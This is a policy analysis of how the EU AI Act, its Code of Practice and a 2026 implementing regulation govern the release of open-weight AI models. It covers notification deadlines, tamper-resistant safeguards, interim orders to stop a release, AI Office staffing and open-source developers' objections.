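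The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. They must tell the Commission about their most powerful models and manage the risks, but they choose the release date. The Commission's ability to act early therefore depends on how much it learns before that date and on whether it could stop a release.

### What a developer must do before publishing

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive months before release. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. This argument could suit very large models built mainly for research, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide on Hugging Face.

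The later steps come from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can voluntarily sign to show that they meet their duties. Providers that do not sign must comply in some other way. Its chapter on models with systemic risk, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, sets most of the deadlines.

Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that its new model will cross the threshold, and plans to publish the weights on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If this is its first such model, it must also adopt a safety framework by 12 April, setting out how much risk it would accept, and give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days. The Model Report, which contains the test results and the company's reasons for going ahead, is not due until 1 June. The full report can come three weeks later if the AI Office has received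 an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith.

So the AI Office may know in April how the company intends to judge its model, but see the evidence only when it receives the report on release day. That delay is tolerable for a closed model, because the company can still switch it off, but people can start downloading an open-weight model the same day.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code mentions changing the licence as a way to restrict supply, but a new licence does not affect copies already released under Apache 2.0. Holding the model back is the only one of these steps that an open-weight developer can be sure will work.

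Measure 4.2 also applies when it is foreseeable that risks will soon become unacceptable, and signatories must leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for people circumventing safeguards. These provisions matter more for open weights because the developer can decide on release only once. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

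An open release can also relax the Code's security requirements for other companies' weaker closed models. Signatories must protect their weights against theft, except for models less capable than one whose weights are already public. If the open model's developer later withdrew it, the exemption would arguably continue for as long as a public mirror remained online.

### Safeguards that survive further training

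Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, including by further training, and that suit the way the company plans to release the model. Many common safeguards do not suit open weights. A developer cannot filter the inputs and outputs of a model running on somebody else's computer, and users can undo training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that existing protections against such tampering are insufficient. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

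Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text on dual-use biology out of the data for some of them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

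These were small models, however, and they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering would probably also work less well against hacking, because much of the knowledge it requires also makes a model good at programming. Developers have to filter the data before training, so if the AI Office first examines a model shortly before release, it can hardly ask for filtering without asking the company to start training again.

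A developer can also test how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level. The result contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it was right to measure what the model could do without safeguards, since users may be able to remove them from open weights.

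Measure 5.1 gives staged access as another example, including "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A developer could offer the model through an API for some months and publish the weights later. The AI Office would then have the Model Report while the developer could still switch the model off. The Code does not mention this case, but it treats the release strategy as a source of risk, so the developer would probably have to update the report before publishing the weights. Staged access would be cheap for Alibaba, which already sells access to its models, but not for a university group without servers.

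### An urgent order to stop a release

If the AI Office considered a planned release dangerous, its most obvious tool would be the interim measures in Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

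The need for an infringement makes it harder to act before release. A company that has notified the Commission and met its deadlines may not have broken any rule before it publishes the model. It may not even be a provider yet, because it has not placed the model on the market. The exemption for testing before release, which has already raised doubts about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, might also protect it.

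The Commission could reply that a power to prevent a model from being made available would lose much of its purpose if it applied only after the first upload. The Commission would have the clearest grounds to act before release if the provider had failed to notify it of the model. In other cases it might have to wait for the upload and act within hours, which would still be far better than acting on day 90.

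Commenters disagreed about the draft of Article 5(3) in April 2026. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, an association whose members include Google and Meta, asked the Commission to delete the provision. It argued that the AI Act and market surveillance law allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that such measures could be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". It also objected that providers would have no right to be heard first. If the Commission kept the power, CCIA Europe wanted it to have to show a "direct and immediate" risk.

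The Future of Life Institute strongly supported the power. Writing for the institute, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. Uuk wanted the text to confirm that interim measures also cover models already on the market, and wanted the Commission to be able to order them after proceedings had begun.

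The Commission rejected most of these requests. It kept the power but limited it to the period before proceedings open, and it did not add a hearing or the clarification about existing models. CCIA Europe's objection to the legal basis seems serious. The regulation rests mainly on two provisions of the Act, which concern procedures for evaluations and fines, and its preamble does not explain where the power to order interim measures comes from. Article 101 also does not list disobeying such an order as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could fine the underlying breach.

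If a court ruled against Article 5(3), the Commission could still use Article 93, which does not require a breach. CCIA Europe's technical objection is weaker before release than after it, because the developer of an open-weight model can easily comply with an order not to upload the weights but cannot retrieve copies once others have them. The association did not discuss recall, but its objection applies better to recall than to the interim measures it opposed.

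### Whether the Commission would know in time

On paper, the implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have when it evaluates the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests. Uuk recommended that evaluators test models both with and without their safeguards. For open weights, the test without safeguards is more informative because the developer cannot count on users to leave them in place.

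The AI Office has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

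The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers. With 36 to 40 staff, that is two to eight people per provider, which might be enough to follow a few important releases closely. But the experts also warned that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. A unit of this size could not examine that many models before release.

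The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026, three organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and for the Commission to use its powers fully, up to removing models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

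The Code helps least with the most important open-weight developers. Mistral signed it, but Meta refused in July 2025, and the Commission's first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese developer. A company that hasn't signed must still notify the Commission and manage systemic risks, but it has not promised to deliver a Model Report by release day. The AI Office would have to request the information, wait for an answer and perhaps demand access to the model, and the company could release the model in the meantime. The Commission is therefore likely to know enough about a planned release from a cooperative European or American developer, but it may not learn of some Chinese releases until they are public.

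### What open-source developers object to

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but it also speaks for many small developers. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comment on the third draft of the Code, the company objected that the draft kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency requirements, a combination it considered worrying for smaller organisations. The final Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

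Much of the cost of examining such risks does not depend on the developer's revenue. A large company can spread it over millions of paying customers, but a laboratory that gives its model away cannot. The Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, which reduces the cost but does not remove it. In August 2025, the community guide on Hugging Face could not identify any open-source model with systemic risk, so the burden was mostly hypothetical then. It will become real for smaller laboratories if training costs keep falling and the threshold stays the same.

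Delaying release would also postpone the safety benefits of openness. Under the Code, signatories should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and one way they can do this is by publishing the weights. Anyone can then test the model, including researchers the developer would never have chosen. An open-source developer could fairly say that it already allows more outside scrutiny than a closed company with a few selected testers. But this scrutiny comes after publication, when the developer can no longer act on what the testers find.

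Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that for much of the world, open weights are one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and providers outside Western rules, where authorities see less of what they do.

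The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns open weights. The argument is stronger against a general ban than against a delay of a few months for a handful of models, because users could turn to the many other open models in the meantime. Some of them, however, would choose models from developers that ignore the EU.

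Gomes also argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because people can remove safeguards from closed models too when the provider lets customers train them further. This is true, but the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data and end the customer's access.

Gomes would prefer to build controls into AI chips instead. Chips would record large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight body, and those that failed to do so would lose some capabilities. This system could one day make it technically possible to recall open weights, since chips might block recalled models, though Gomes does not propose it for that purpose. Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years and that it would need the cooperation of a few manufacturers, above all Nvidia and TSMC, neither of which is European. The proposal would also tie the most capable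 models to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download them.

### Opening models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle position. They would base each model's openness on a rigorous risk assessment, and would have developers publish weights only if credible evidence shows they can manage the risks. Most models would presumably pass easily. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue against treating such different models alike.

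This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which open-source advocates can reasonably resist. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They also have little direct evidence of the economic benefits, and rely on estimates for open projects in general, such as €65–95 billion a year for the EU economy. A regulator would have to weigh catastrophic harm against economic benefit with little direct evidence of either. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for proof is riskier with open weights, because the proof could arrive after the dangerous model is in circulation.

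The proposal would also address the Code's reliance on each company's own definition of acceptable risk. Common tiers would let the AI Office compare models and concentrate its staff on the few that could give a small group dangerous new abilities. The Commission could ask developers of those models to publish the weights only after a period of API access and a test of the model without its safeguards. It could make this request through its informal dialogues without changing the law, although a developer in a hurry could refuse.
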